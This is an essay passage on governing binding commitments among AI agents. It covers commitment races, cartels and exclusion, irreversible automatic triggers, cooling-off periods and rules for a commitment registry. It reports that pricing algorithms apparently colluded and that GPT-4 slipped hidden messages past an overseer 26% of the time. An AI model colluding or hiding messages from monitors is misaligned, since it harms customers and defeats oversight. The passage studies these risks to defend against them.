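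*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could escape a commitment race by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The essay now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

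The argument for commitment races is theoretical, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that they are a big problem. Still, a registry can prevent them among its own users with little effort by refusing one-sided demands and recording only a complete division that every claimant has signed. If it accepts one-sided demands, it could hold them as provisional for a day, cancel any that clash and divide the calls equally.

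### Agreements against outsiders

Suppose the four firms also sell competing services to the same customers. If all of them limit their sales, prices stay high and each firm earns 10. A firm that sells more gains 4 and costs each of the others 2. These payoffs are the same as in the API pool, so a charge of 6 would enforce this cartel as effectively as it enforces the quotas.

The difference is the effect on customers. The firms gain 8 a day, but if the high prices cost customers 15, the firms and customers together lose 7. The contract, the meter readings and the payments don't show that loss. The theorem that payment contracts lead to the best total doesn't rule out such an agreement either, because the total includes only the agents in the game. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion, with mutual cooperation as the outcome to prevent.

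An agreement to exclude a fifth user is just as hard to recognise, because it can use the same list of permitted logins that protects the pool from freeloaders. Suppose Firm E asks to join, which would cut equal quotas from 1,000 calls to 800. The daily payoff to each of the four firms would fall from 10 to 8, and Firm E would get 12. The total would rise from 40 to 44, but the four would lose 8 between them, so they would prefer to keep Firm E out. If Firm E can pay each of them 2.5 a day, all five gain by letting it in. If it can't pay, or the four want to keep a competitor from growing, they will probably refuse.

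A reviewer from outside the group can judge whether each restriction is justified, which the device can't do. The quotas on API calls have an obvious justification, because the pool holds only 4,000 calls. A limit on sales needs a similar one. The reviewer can also publish the proposed terms and give customers and excluded firms time to object.

Reviewing every agreement might do more harm than good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agreements are collusive, and a reviewer stops 80% of those but also 10% of the 950 useful ones. The reviewer stops 40 collusive agreements and 95 useful ones. If only 100 agreements mention prices, sales, customers or who may join, including all 50 collusive ones, reviewing just those 100 stops the same 40 collusive agreements and only 5 useful ones. Collusive agreements that hide their purpose in other clauses would escape review.

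Refusing to register a cartel deprives it of automatic penalties, but it may survive without them. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing petrol stations after German stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues, who describe the study, take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. Reading agents' messages may not be enough to detect collusion. In an experiment Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and stronger models did better than weaker ones. Reviewers therefore need to watch prices, output and admissions as well as text. The monitor in the governance-graph experiment, for example, used market data.

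### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent may also bind its own principal to something unwanted. Suppose Firm B's agent misreads an instruction and agrees to buy 500 useless vouchers a day for a year, at 0.02 each. The firm then pays 10 a day, which is everything it earns from the pool, and a smart contract collects the money automatically. Because Firm B can't stop the payments, the seller can rely on the deal, but Firm B also can't correct the mistake.

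Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem with far higher stakes. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear attack incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues note that there would have been little chance to override the system once it was triggered. Leskelä points out that unforeseen details such as unusual weather nearly caused mistaken launches during the Cold War, and that a trigger is harder to design the less one understands the other side. The Soviet Union also told outsiders little about Perimeter, so it lost some of the deterrence of an automatic threat while still taking on much of the danger.

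Human oversight doesn't always prevent such errors. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system but didn't, because they trusted it. Oversight can also weaken a commitment. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand control to the machine.

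The timing of human intervention matters a great deal. A *cooling-off period*, in which any firm may withdraw freely, does little harm if it comes before the agreement takes effect. In the pool example, the four firms lose 8 in total from one day's delay, and the agreement is just as binding afterwards. All the cooling-off periods should end together, because otherwise a firm could wait until the others were bound and then withdraw. Requiring a person's approval before signing has the same advantage, as long as that person has time to read the terms.

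A power to intervene later has a greater drawback, because it can weaken the penalties that deter overdrawing. At the monitor's error rates from the discussion of penalties, overdrawing gains a firm 4 but raises its average charge by 4.5. Suppose each firm's officer may cancel charges that look mistaken, but in practice cancels correct and mistaken charges at the same rate. If officers cancel more than one charge in nine, overdrawing becomes profitable again. It would be better to let a firm leave a contract at any time by paying for the loss its departure causes. Firm B would then owe the voucher seller its lost profit instead of a year's payments.

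Agents that trade vouchers within seconds can't wait for a person to approve each trade. A firm could let its agent sign alone when it could lose at most, say, 10, and require a cooling-off period and an officer's approval for anything larger. Hammond and colleagues also recommend research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. Any power to renegotiate needs limits, because otherwise agents could keep bargaining over terms they had already agreed to.

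### Whether the ability to commit does more good than harm

The optimistic case rests on the idea that much conflict comes from the lack of binding agreements. Leskelä cites a standard view in international relations that states can't avoid war indefinitely, even when all of them would prefer peace, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to it. They also spend heavily preparing for attacks. AI systems that could bind themselves might avoid both the conflict and the spending. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War, and that a credible Russian promise not to expand might have prevented it.

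Leskelä also suggests that the ability might favour cooperation over threats, because verifying a complex agent's intentions takes effort from both sides. Partners in a trade will make that effort, but the target of a threat can refuse. For example, if Firm D had to let the other firms inspect its systems before they could believe its threat, they could decline to inspect them.

Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but may be too crude for complicated agreements. This considerably weakens the argument as applied to present-day agents, because smart contracts are such devices. Firm D's deposit, for example, needs only a few lines of code and a meter reading. Greater transparency doesn't always help either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues in which the ability to simulate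 other agents could restore cooperation when distrust was the only obstacle, but could also reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

The pessimistic case concerns the worst outcomes more than the average. In the pool, the four firms get a total of 32 with no device and 40 with one, but a flood, which can be credibly threatened only with a device, would reduce the total to 24. If floods happened on a fraction *r* of days, the average would be 40 − 16*r*, which is above 32 as long as floods happen on fewer than half of days. So the device could raise the average a good deal and still produce some days that are worse than any without it.

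The average changes if the damage is permanent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a flood makes the provider close the account for good, after which everyone gets 0. Over the 92 days of the agreement, the firms would expect a total of about 2,410, compared with 2,944 if they overdrew every day without a device. With a daily chance of 0.1%, they would expect about 3,520, so the device would be worth having.

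Both assessments can therefore be right, and much of the disagreement is about stakes. For API quotas, with a limit on calls and a bond of 12, nobody can lose much, so the ability to commit is probably good on balance. For weapons or essential infrastructure, even a small chance of an irreversible mistake may outweigh years of smoother cooperation.

Designers can also choose devices that help cooperation more than coercion. Hammond and colleagues favour reputation systems for this reason. A reputation for carrying out threats is hard to build, because the agent has to carry some out and then escape punishment. Designers can make a similar choice about what a registry accepts.

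### What a registry should refuse

The four firms' registry should still accept a commitment not to pay extortion, since it takes nothing from anyone. It should refuse:

- *Threats against people who haven't signed.* If a commitment would harm an outsider unless the outsider gives something up, the agent should have to show that it would want to take the same action anyway.
- *One-sided demands on a shared resource.* The registry should record a division only when every claimant has signed it.
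- *Unreviewed terms on prices, sales, customers or admission.* An outside reviewer should read them first, and the people they affect should have time to object.
- *Terms that the reviewer can't read.* Firms may publish only a hash to protect their privacy, but the reviewer needs the full text.
- *Commitments with no end date or no limit on losses.* Each should state when it expires, the most that a party can lose and what it costs to leave.
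- *Large commitments that only an agent has approved.* Above a published limit, an officer should sign, and the commitment should take effect only after a cooling-off period.
- *Automatic triggers for irreversible actions.* A person with enough time and information to refuse should make the final decision, even if this makes the commitment less credible.
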